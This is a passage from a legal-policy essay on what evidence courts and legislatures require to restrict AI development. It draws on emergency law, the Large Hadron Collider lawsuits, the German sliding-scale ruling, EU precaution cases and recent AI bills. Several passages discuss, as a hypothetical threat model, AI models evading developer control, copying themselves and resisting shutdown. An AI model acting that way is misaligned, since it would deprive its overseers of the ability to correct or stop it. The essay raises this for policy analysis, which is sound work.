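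This is less deferential than the Law Lords' approach to the emergency after 2001. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary on the ruling, observes that common law courts have normally deferred by reflex when reviewing declarations of emergency. The wording of the law probably explains part of the difference. The phrase "threatening the life of the nation" leaves much to judgement, while the Canadian Parliament had deliberately defined its terms narrowly.

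The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups, according to the docket in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). One issue is which principles courts should apply when they review an emergency declaration. Written arguments are due in the first half of 2027, and the Court has not yet set a hearing date.

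### Where the AI forecasts pass and fail

Of the legal requirements for an emergency, AI forecasts most easily meet the one for severity. The death of a tenth of humanity would threaten the organised life of any community, and extinction or permanent rule by machines would meet even Lord Hoffmann's test. But some surveys count $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Under the United Nations principles, economic difficulties alone can't justify derogation, and the Canadian courts reasoned similarly about the blockades, so a government could not rely on those surveys.

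Timing is the main obstacle. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave an AI-caused global catastrophe only a 0.3% chance by 2030. Few officials in 2001 would have put the chance of a serious al-Qaeda attack on Britain within four years anywhere near that low. A government cannot use the exception for distant perils either, because that exception requires near certainty, and a 10% chance by 2100 fails that requirement almost as clearly as 0.4% does. Someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would have a better argument, but would still have to explain why the government should trust his estimate over the panel's.

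A supporter of a halt could reply that the last chance to prevent a catastrophe may come long before the catastrophe itself. If a model could evade human control soon after training, the government would need to act before the training run, which might be imminent even if any deaths were decades away. This fits Brandeis's reason for caring about imminence, and the Strasbourg court's view that a state may act against an attack that could come without warning. However, the government would need evidence that a particular kind of system was close to being able to evade control. A test in which a model copied itself and resisted shutdown would be much stronger evidence of this than another survey.

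*Dennis* gives the opposite result. If extinction would kill eight billion people, the lower forecast of 0.4% implies 32 million expected deaths, and the higher forecast of 10% implies 800 million. Either figure would justify a severe restriction that removed the danger. The forecasters' disagreement therefore makes little difference under the most permissive test or the strict ones, because both forecasts pass *Dennis* and fail *Brandenburg* and Article 25.

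It does matter under a standard like the one in *Addington*. Suppose a government had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the risk of extinction exceeds 1.25%, the threshold from the earlier worked case. In the 2022 tournament, between half and three-quarters of the AI experts gave a higher figure, but at most about a quarter of the superforecasters did. If the share of forecasters is a rough guide to how sure a court should be, the experts alone might just meet the standard. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the share to between 25% and 50%, which would fail even the ordinary civil standard. Counting forecasters is a crude method because they are not independent, but a judge with little other evidence might have nothing better.

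| Test | Severity | Likelihood | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, as the Strasbourg court applies it | Passes | Could pass, if judges defer to the government | Doubtful without evidence of a specific danger |
| Siracusa Principles | Passes | Fails if forecasts are the only evidence | Fails |
| Necessity between states | Passes | Fails | Fails unless catastrophe is nearly certain |
| *Dennis* | Passes | Passes on both forecasts | No separate requirement |
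| *Brandenburg* | Can't make up for the other elements | Fails | Fails |
| *Addington* | Left to state law | Depends on which forecasters count | No separate requirement |
| Emergencies Act | Passes if violence or danger to life is at stake | Doubtful without objective grounds | Doubtful, since an emergency must be urgent and temporary |

A government that satisfied these elements would still have to defend the measure itself, and the Belmarsh ruling suggests how it might lose. A halt that exempted military laboratories, or that let companies move their training runs to a neighbouring country, would raise the same doubt as a law that detained only foreign suspects. In a dispute between states, a government that had subsidised AI development for years might also be unable to plead necessity because it had contributed too much to the danger.

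A state may not need an emergency to restrict AI development. Companies' property rights and researchers' freedom of expression are qualified rights, and both the Greek case and the United Nations principles rule out derogation where ordinary restrictions would be adequate. An ordinary restriction does not require an imminent danger, though the state must still show a pressing need and restrict the right no more than its purpose requires. American courts require even less when a law only regulates business. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Even the lower forecast would meet that test, so American developers would have a strong reason to argue that training a model is speech.

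## What have courts and lawmakers required when the danger itself is scientifically disputed?

A state that restricts AI by ordinary law still has to deal with experts who disagree about whether the danger is real. Judges faced a similar dispute over whether the Large Hadron Collider could end the world when CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start it.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together in a ring 27 kilometres around. In 2001 two teams of theorists calculated that the collisions could produce microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions. Most physicists expected any such black hole to vanish immediately, but a few critics feared that one would survive, settle inside the Earth and consume it.

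### Four attempts to stop the collider

Opponents of CERN's Large Hadron Collider sued in Switzerland, Strasbourg, Hawaii and Germany. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reports that the Swiss courts dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. The European Court of Human Rights refused to block the launch, planned for 10 September 2008, in a short email that gave no reasons. The court had yet to rule on a complaint that the experiment violated the right to life, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*.

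The Hawaiian plaintiffs were a retired radiation safety officer, Walter Wagner, and a Spanish science writer, Luis Sancho. They argued that American agencies, which had helped fund and build the collider, should first have studied its environmental effects. As Cuniberti (2008) explains in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, the law they relied on covers only a "major federal action", and the judge found none. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue.

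These courts never had to say how much evidence a plaintiff would need. The German courts came much closer to the question.

### The German sliding scale

A German citizen living in Zurich warned that CERN's Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth, in the worst case in less than five years. She wanted the German government to use its membership of CERN to limit the collider's energy to the level older machines had already reached, at least until experiments had disproved her warning. Courts in Cologne and Münster refused to order the government to do this, so she complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010).

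The Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint on 18 February 2010, but it said that the right to life in the German constitution obliges the state to protect people from others. The greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Where many people could suffer serious harm, early signs that a danger is developing can be enough to require action. A scientific project's "apocalyptic" consequences must be practically excluded, given the current state of science and technology.

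The Court also said that a possible catastrophe counts only if someone can follow how it would come about, and scientists are either discussing it or unable to exclude it completely. The state must then take suitable precautions, or stop if it is itself taking part in the dangerous activity. Possibilities that don't meet this test are residual risk, which everyone has to live with because nobody can rule out future harm with absolute certainty.

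Although physicists had discussed microscopic black holes in their journals, the Court found the complainant "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", in the translation quoted by *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

Her main argument was that the majority of physicists had not disproved the minority's theory by experiment. The Court replied that she could not make her case by demanding that the government refute her warning. According to the documents before the Court, even the minority claimed only that nobody had yet disproved their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. The majority rejected those assumptions and considered the minority's scenarios already disproved. To raise a reasonable doubt, she had to engage with such objections at an adequate scientific level.

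By her own account, some of her supporting ideas, such as "Atto-Quasar", were unpublished and not worked out even in outline. She also reasoned in a circle, arguing that the experiments were dangerous because they might cause the disasters she had predicted.

The size of the predicted disaster did not remove any of these requirements. Even someone who predicts the destruction of the Earth has to show at least a conceivable connection between the experiment and that result. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people could stop any research by inventing a disaster, and officials couldn't tell relevant warnings from mere prophecies.

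The coherence requirement addresses the main weakness of the *Dennis* test. Like *Dennis*, the German scale lets the gravity of a harm compensate for its improbability, but only after someone has coherently explained how the harm could happen. A claim without such an explanation fails, however many people the harm would kill.

The Constitutional Court left the scientific judgement mostly to the government. The government must use the available sources of knowledge, carry out a proper risk analysis and consider every defensible view, though it needn't follow them all. A court can find a breach of the duty only if the state took no precautions or wholly inadequate ones. Parliament had its own advice in a paper by its research service, Lübbert's *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (2008), which was revised five days before the planned launch.

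The woman lost again in October 2012, when the administrative court in Münster saw no objective reason to doubt CERN's own safety reports, according to AFP's *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012).

The 2010 order has limited authority because it came from a three-judge chamber declining to accept a complaint. The Court also left open whether the duty covers dangers created by an international organisation to which Germany belongs. The Court would face a related question about AI, since most leading developers are foreign companies.

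### Would a complaint about AI do better?

A complaint about AI would probably have a better chance than the collider complaint of passing the coherence test. The Constitutional Court said that isolated warnings are not enough, and warnings about AI are not isolated. More than a third of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Some of the people who build AI argue that such an outcome is possible, whereas almost all the physicists who built the collider rejected the black hole theory.

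Parts of the feared mechanism can also be tested. If the worry is that a model will evade its developer's control and copy itself, independent researchers can check whether it tries to do so and whether it succeeds. The woman in Zurich, by contrast, proposed chains of events that nobody could check separately from the disaster itself.

A government would also struggle to show that an AI catastrophe is practically excluded. Even the lower forecast of 0.4% seems too high for that. Some superforecasters gave figures close to zero, but a government relying on them would have to answer the objection that their reasoning might be wrong.

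A survey would help to show that the warning deserves attention, but an AI complainant would also need to give a coherent account of how the catastrophe would happen. The complainant would have to explain why safeguards would fail, why people wouldn't notice in time, and how the system would get the means to kill billions. Many researchers who gave 10% may never have worked through those steps.

The judges could also check the warning against established physics. The Constitutional Court could say that a fear must not conflict with a field's established background knowledge. AI has no comparably established theory of what goals a system will acquire in training, so it is harder either to dismiss a warning as contradicting the science or to derive one from it. A court might accept that loss of control is a possibility scientists discuss and still have little idea how to assess the government's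 response.

The Constitutional Court distinguished the collider from its nuclear power cases of the 1970s. Everyone in those cases agreed that radioactive material could kill, and the dispute was whether engineers could contain it. The fear that someone will use AI to make a virus is fairly similar to the nuclear cases, because nobody doubts that a virus could kill millions and the dispute is over how much a model would help. Loss of control is more like the collider, since experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all. A complainant would benefit from keeping the two claims separate.

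### A duty to protect people is not a licence to restrict others

A German court could accept that the state had to do something about AI without accepting that it could halt a company's training runs. The sliding scale determines only when the state owes protection to people in danger, not what it may do to somebody else to provide that protection.

The woman in Zurich wanted her government to press for a limit on an experiment that Germany helped to run. The limit would have affected the physicists' freedom of research, and the Court warned against demanding so much caution that research suffers. But she wasn't asking the state to stop a private company from using its own equipment.

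German law would normally require an act of parliament to halt AI development, and the halt would have to pass a proportionality test. The state's duty to protect life supplies the legitimate aim, which matters because the German constitution allows limits on research only for the sake of other constitutional values. The government would still have to show that the halt could reduce the danger, that no gentler measure would work as well, and that the burden on developers was not out of proportion to the benefit.

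The state can therefore have a duty to act on much weaker evidence than it would need to justify a halt. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.4%, catastrophe is not practically excluded, so the state would arguably have to act. But in the earlier worked case, a measure that removed 1% of the risk was justified only if that probability was above 1.25%. The duty leaves the state a wide choice of means, so it could act in some other way, perhaps by testing models and requiring incident reports.

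A leading European Union case on the evidence needed to justify a restriction concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. In 1998 the EU's governments, acting through the Council, banned it because they feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had not found an immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, the only company making the drug, sued over the ban.

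In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that authorities may take preventive measures before a risk is conclusively proven or people fall ill. The data available at the time must adequately support the risk, and the authorities must first have it assessed as thoroughly as they can. They may not rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on conjecture that has not been scientifically verified, or demand zero risk.

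The Court ruled against Pfizer and allowed the Council to depart from its committee's conclusion as long as the Council gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The Council could cite reports from several national and international bodies and a new Danish experiment on rats.

*Pfizer* is at least as useful to a government that wants to regulate while scientists disagree as it is to the opponents of precaution who often cite it. Such a government needs some research on the danger itself. A median forecast of AI catastrophe, offered alone, looks rather like the hypothetical approach that the Court rejected. Tests in which models evaded their safeguards would be closer to the evidence in *Pfizer*, which showed resistant bacteria in animals but left open whether the problem would spread to people. Even then, the comparison overstates the case for halting AI development, since the Council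 banned one use of a few antibiotics and did not stop drug research.

### Judging the experts when the science is out of reach

The German courts relied on the government, which relied on physicists who had a large stake in the answer. Johnson, an American law professor, thinks judges should not defer so easily. He looked for a way for a judge who can't follow the physics to decide whether a safety assurance deserves trust.

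American judges screen expert evidence by asking, among other things, whether anyone can test the expert's theory and whether other scientists accept it. These questions work badly for the theory that a physics experiment could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. The only experiment that could confirm it would cause that destruction. Scientific acceptance is not much help either, because the complaint is that the scientific community has misjudged its own experiment. Nearly every qualified witness also had a personal stake, fearing either for their career or for the planet.

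Weighing costs and benefits in money works no better. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, tried it in 2004 for an older collider on Long Island. He put its benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion, the chance of disaster over ten years at one in a million, and the loss from human extinction at $500 trillion. The net benefit was

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion.

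Posner admitted that his figure for the annual research benefit was arbitrary. Johnson chose figures that he considered just as reasonable, $3 billion for the benefits and $180 trillion for extinction, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. A judge could still use such calculations to learn which assumptions matter most, but it would be reckless to decide a case on a single calculation.

Johnson would have judges examine how the safety claim was developed, starting with the theory behind it, since a theory deserves less trust if it is new or still changing. CERN's argument for safety changed repeatedly. In 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. After theorists found in 2001 that CERN's new collider might, CERN's 2003 safety report said any black hole would evaporate. A respected physicist questioned the theory of evaporation in 2004, and the 2008 report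 relied instead on observations of eight white dwarf stars.

A judge would next consider how easily the scientists could have made an ordinary mistake, given the length of the argument and the quality of the data. For five of the eight stars, the safety paper cited a single set of observations published in 2007. The astronomers who made them probably didn't expect them to be used as evidence that the Earth was safe.

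Johnson also wants judges to look for group pressure and self-deception. Physicists who have spent twenty years on a machine will find it painful to think that it could kill everyone, and colleagues who raise doubts may suffer for doing so. A court can order people to testify and hand over documents, so it might discover whether anyone had kept quiet about their doubts.

Johnson's last concern is self-interest. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, and one of them co-wrote the main safety paper with a physicist who was about to take up a visiting post there. He says a drug company that tested its own product this way would face a scandal. Experts with an interest in an experiment may also accept more risk than other people would. The physicists who reviewed the Long Island collider calculated, on one set of assumptions, that the risk of destroying the Earth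 was below one in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin. They withdrew the remark after a critic objected.

His later *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* adds a consistency test that compares what experts say about their own project with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall was extremely certain that the collider was safe, but when she wrote about the financial crisis, she said that experts had ignored unlikely events, made hidden assumptions and had conflicts of interest.

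These are sensible questions, and a judge could ask nearly the same ones about an AI developer's assurances, which employees also usually write under pressure to release a product. They also apply to the close-knit community that gives many of the warnings, whose members might find it awkward to say publicly that the danger was exaggerated. Johnson designed his method mainly to assess reassurances, but a judge who applied it to only one side would be favoring the other.

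The method also stops short of a verdict. It can reveal that a safety case is weak, but a weak safety case isn't evidence of danger, and almost any large research project would show some signs of group loyalty and self-interest. The German court would probably say that doubts about scientists' motives can't replace an account of how the harm would happen. Johnson himself thought the odds of a disaster slim and took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. (Years of safe operation don't quite settle the matter, because on one scenario in CERN's own analysis a black hole would need 300,000 years to grow dangerous.)

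American courts may have less room for Johnson's approach than he hoped. He relied partly on a 1946 case in which a railway feared that a coal mine would bring a mountainside down on its trains. The trial judge thought this would take an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed the ruling, saying that it "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson also relied on rulings that let a judge halt an activity temporarily if there are "serious questions" and the balance of hardship strongly favours the plaintiff. But in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Nobody could have shown that for the collider, and a plaintiff who relied on a 10% forecast of AI catastrophe couldn't either. Congress or a state legislature will probably have to pass a law before American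 judges can stop a model on weaker evidence.

### The evidence AI laws ask for

Most AI safety laws so far apply without proof of danger, because they don't stop anyone from building or releasing a model. California's Senate Bill 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state doesn't have to show that any particular model is dangerous. Developers must plan for "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let the state block its model.

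The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would have had to decide how much risk is reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

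Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation of its model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. The Commission may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. For a recall, the article does not repeat the requirement of serious concern. It requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. A developer that challenged a recall would presumably cite *Pfizer* and argue that a recall requires evidence at least as strong as a lesser step does.

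The concern must come from an evaluation, so a survey of forecasters could not be enough under the wording on risk reduction, though it might give the Commission a reason to evaluate the model. In practice, this resembles the coherence requirement, since the evaluators must find something about the model that others can examine. But "substantiated" requires much less than proof that a catastrophe is likely, and Article 93 does not require the harm to be imminent.

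The United States government acted without any such procedure in June 2026, when it issued a directive on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner asked why companies could release such systems without testing if even this administration considered them a security risk. Senator Elizabeth Warren referred to the measure as export controls. If it rested on the main export control statute, the government did not have to convince a judge first, and Congress has exempted decisions under that statute from the usual court review of agency action. The evidence an American official must show may therefore depend more on whether a model's users are abroad than on how dangerous the model is.

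### The bills in Congress

Anthropic published its own framework the same month. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic named four such risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.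 The list omits faster AI development, the fourth risk in the June framework. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic responded that it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

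In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a rival proposal in the House of Representatives, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Grande (2026), in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The government would not first have to prove that a catastrophe was near. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but thought its bar on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

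In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on another bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that sources considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. By late October, disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

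| Measure | Evidence of danger required | What the government could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None before the duties apply | Fine developers that break the rules | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None before the duties apply | Fine developers that break the rules | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation, at least for risk reduction | Request safeguards, restriction or recall, backed by fines | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
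| US directive on two Anthropic models | The government's own security judgement | Control foreign access | Issued in June 2026 |
| House draft | None before the duties apply | Make developers address and disclose risks | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable and imminent risk, shown to a judge | Block a model's release or use | Under revision in October 2026 |

Anthropic's test almost reverses the German scale. It sets the amount of harm low, at 51 serious injuries, but requires imminence however large the harm. If a model had a 1% chance of causing human extinction over the next thirty years, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, but the government might be unable to act because none of them was imminent. It could, however, stop a model that was about to help somebody seriously injure 51 people.

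The requirement has some merit, because a government that could block models based on forecasts of distant harm could also use those forecasts to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026. Involving a judge and requiring imminent danger would protect developers from such treatment, including the company that wrote the test and its competitors.

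The judge would depend heavily on the evaluators, so Johnson's questions about self-interest apply to them too. Under the draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who hoped for another contract might still be reluctant to report bad news. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it. A judge might then have only days to understand a system that its own developers don't fully understand.

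Much also depends on whether the deaths have to be imminent, or only the loss of the last chance to prevent them. If losing the last chance is enough, the government could act before a release when tests suggested that this particular model could escape control.

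## Which measures could pass on today's evidence?

The same forecast can justify one measure but not another, because measures differ in how seriously they wrong people and in how much risk they remove. The threshold formula, p* = R / (e × L), allows a rough comparison. The table uses eight billion lives for L, the loss from extinction. Nobody has measured R, the moral harm a measure does, or e, the share of the risk it removes, so the figures for both are assumed for illustration only. The forecasts are the medians of the two groups in the 2022 tournament and the two in the 2023 collaboration.

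| Measure | R in lives (stipulated) | e (stipulated) | Threshold p* | Sceptics, 2023 (0.12%) | Superforecasters, 2022 (0.38%) | AI experts, 2022 (3%) | Concerned group, 2023 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0125% | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Temporary halt on training | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1.25% | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Reproductive enhancement that overrides rights | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 125% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

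The reporting duty passes if the probability of catastrophe is at least one in 8,000. The sceptics' median, the lowest, is nearly ten times that, so the duty would still pass if it were only a ninth as effective as assumed. A forecaster who put the risk at practically zero would reject the duty, but would have to be very sure of the reasoning behind that number. The duty is more likely to fail because nobody acts on the reports. If an agency files them unread, the duty's effectiveness, e, is zero and even a small burden is unjustified, whatever the forecast.

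The halt would have to remove at least 3.3% of the risk to pass under the superforecasters' median estimate, but only 0.42% under the AI experts' median.

A smaller death toll makes both measures harder to justify. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the lowest toll that counts as a catastrophe in the 2026 expert panel's forecasts, the thresholds would rise tenfold, to 0.125% for the reporting duty and 12.5% for the halt. The panel's median forecast of 5% by 2100 and its 10% forecast for a world of rapid progress would both still support the duty but not the halt. A 5% probability would justify the halt only if the catastrophe killed at least two billion people on average.

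Enhancement would fail even if extinction were certain, because removing 0.01% of the risk would then save 800,000 lives on average, which is less than R. That result depends heavily on the guess that e is 0.01%. At a 20% risk, the measure would pass if it were a little over six times as effective as the table assumes, so its supporters can reasonably ask what the guess is based on.

### What the threshold leaves out

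A measure can meet its probability threshold and still be wrong, because the formula leaves out whether the danger is imminent, whether the government can reverse the measure, and whether a milder one would work.

The reporting duty does well on all of these. It doesn't depend on an emergency, and a legislature can repeal it, although repeal wouldn't make secrets that companies had already disclosed secret again. Voluntary reporting would be milder, but companies have good reasons not to volunteer bad news.

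A government can lift a halt on training, but that won't help patients who died waiting for a medicine it delayed. A harder question is whether a narrower rule would be enough. If people fear that a particular model will help someone build a weapon, the government could forbid its release or require the developer to store it securely, without stopping anyone else's training. Justifying a general halt requires evidence of a danger that arises during training or that controls on individual models would miss.

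Enhancement has the weakest case of these measures because germline edits would remain after a law promoting them expired. There are also milder ways to get more or better safety researchers, such as paying capable adults to change fields. A reader commenting on *New cause area* (2026), a post arguing for work on human intelligence, pointed out that removing lead from children's surroundings raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. The author welcomed this but replied that humanity particularly needs more exceptionally intelligent people, which lead removal is not designed to produce.

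### Which kinds of enhancement override a right?

The case for enhancement as a response to AI comes largely from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep AI from destroying humanity. He concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and he thinks nobody else is either. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advocate editing the genes of embryos. He hopes some of the resulting children will solve the problem.

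Enhancement raises a claim for the child, as well as for parents, women and disabled people, and the child's claim depends on the method. Editing changes a particular embryo, which can't consent. A child born through embryo selection would not otherwise have existed, so it is harder to say that the selection wronged that child.

If parents choose freely and the method is safe, enhancement might not override anyone's rights. *The principle of genomic liberty*, which states the proponents' position, holds that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes and that this right protects them from state regulation. On that view, the present bans override rights. Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States prohibit embryo editing for reproduction, according to Mother Jones. But critics can accept much parental freedom and still object that editing imposes unknown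 risks on people who never agreed to them.

Governments can also support voluntary use without directing it. Israel pays for IVF and genetic testing for up to two births per family, mainly to prevent Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease. Payments become troubling when they favour particular people or traits. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay from the Berkeley Genomics Project, describes a hypothetical government that pays only light-skinned people to have children. That policy is plainly wrong even though it forces nobody. A government that made selection compulsory, or withheld ordinary benefits from parents who declined it, would clearly override rights.

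The same essay opposes any such use of state power. It observes that when a policy promises a benefit to all of society, people weigh that benefit against the harm to one person's autonomy and favour the benefit. Governments used such reasoning in the first half of the twentieth century to justify hundreds of thousands of forced or pressured sterilisations. The threshold formula invites a similar comparison, since L can be eight billion and each person whose right the state overrides counts as one. *New cause area* therefore calls for a "motivational firewall" between the hope of reducing AI risk and the choices that clinics offer to parents, so that nobody pressures a family by appealing to humanity's benefit.

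Another reader doubted that good intentions would help, because the people who develop a technology don't decide how governments use it. That worry is fair, especially about a government that already believes extinction is near. Still, the main advocates of enhancement don't support compelling people to have more intelligent children in order to survive AI.

The voluntary option also affects e, because a coercive programme can be credited only with what it adds to the results of voluntary use, and that may be very little.

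### How much would it help, and when?

Embryo selection, the method available now, has a weak effect. According to a 2019 study in *Cell*, cited by Mother Jones, parents who choose among five embryos can expect an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. If that gain shifted the usual bell curve without changing its shape, 100,000 selected children would include about 230 with an IQ above 145, compared with 135 otherwise. If one in a hundred of the extra 95 took up AI safety, the programme would add about one researcher.

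Proponents are counting on stronger methods, such as making eggs from stem cells and repeating rounds of selection or editing. No clinic can offer these yet. In 2025, doctors in Pennsylvania treated a baby with a custom gene-editing therapy, but they changed two DNA base pairs in a well-understood gene and only in his liver. Intelligence involves a very large number of genes, most of them poorly understood.

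Children born through reprogenetics would then have to grow up before they could contribute. In *Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen puts this built-in delay at 15 to 20 years and concedes that the technology is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15. A critic of *New cause area* thought 20 to 25 years was a more realistic time to produce an active researcher. Even if the strong methods already existed, a programme that began today could hardly produce a birth before late 2027, so its first graduates would start work in the late 2040s.

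The expert panel's forecasts leave some chance that this would work in time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, if AGI arrives this century, the median expert gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert also puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, and about three of those five percentage points fall after 2050, when the first children would be adults. But forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress so far. Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI is 2038. He treats that date as the deadline for making AI safe, and the children would then be about ten.

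Overriding rights for the sake of enhancement is hard to justify whether the catastrophe is near or distant. A near catastrophe may well be an emergency, but enhancement would come too late. Enhancement might help if the catastrophe is forty years away, but that is hard to call an emergency, and the government would have decades to persuade people instead of compelling them. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is among the best arguments for emergency powers, but on that estimate enhancement would be almost worthless.

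### The proponents' best reply

Benson-Tilsen answers that nobody should be confident that AGI is close, and that even someone who thinks it probably is close has a reason to work on enhancement. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived already. The median arrival is then less than 14 years away. Suppose also that AGI would be fatal unless somebody has first found a way to make the world safe, and that enhancement would bring this about in year 40 instead of year 50. The gain is the chance that AGI arrives in between:

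0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 12.9% − 7.7% = about 5 percentage points.

If the chance is 10% a year, the median arrival is less than seven years away, and the gain is still about one percentage point. Reducing extinction risk by one point saves 80 million lives on average, far more than the million in the table.

The arithmetic is right and is a good answer to the claim that short timelines make the project pointless. But the result assumes that AGI is fatal by default and that enhancement is certain to make the world safe. Suppose instead that AGI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and that there is a 10% chance that enhanced people find a solution nobody else would have found. The 5-point gain shrinks to about 0.026 points, or two million lives, which would still pass. If the programme only brings the solution forward by one year, from year 50 to year 49, the figure is about 160,000 lives and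 the measure fails. Even one year may be an overestimate, because a coercive programme could count only the time it saved beyond what voluntary research and use would have saved.

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) could also increase the risk from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) says several people have asked him whether more intelligent people would build dangerous AI sooner. He thinks HIA would probably help but says he is still not sure, and he devoted a second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, to the ways it might hurt.

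His other argument is that a halt to AI development gives people time, but they also need a way to use it, and he thinks making advanced AI safe may be too hard for humanity as it is. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. Anyone who proposes a halt should be able to say what will have changed by the end of it. But a halt long enough for children to grow up is a far greater burden than a temporary one. If each year of the halt were morally as bad as losing a million lives, a twenty-year halt would have to remove 2.5% of the risk to pass, even on a 10% forecast.

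A proponent might add that the children need so long to grow up that now is the last chance to start, even if the catastrophe is decades away. This is a reason to fund the research early and perhaps to let parents use the results, but it doesn't show that the government needs to override anyone's rights, since an early start leaves more time for voluntary methods to work.

Methods for raising adults' intelligence would avoid the twenty-year wait. Benson-Tilsen says he would work on them if he thought they could succeed sooner, but he doubts they could. Geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, whereas each experiment on an adult brain might take months or years and produce a single data point.

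### Powers that wait for a trigger

The disagreement between forecasters matters most for the halt. A government could impose a halt, reject it, or pass a law now that would impose it only if a specified event occurred. Transformer noted that one proposal for evidence-based AI policy, to decide in advance which evidence leads to which response, closely resembles *if-then commitments*.

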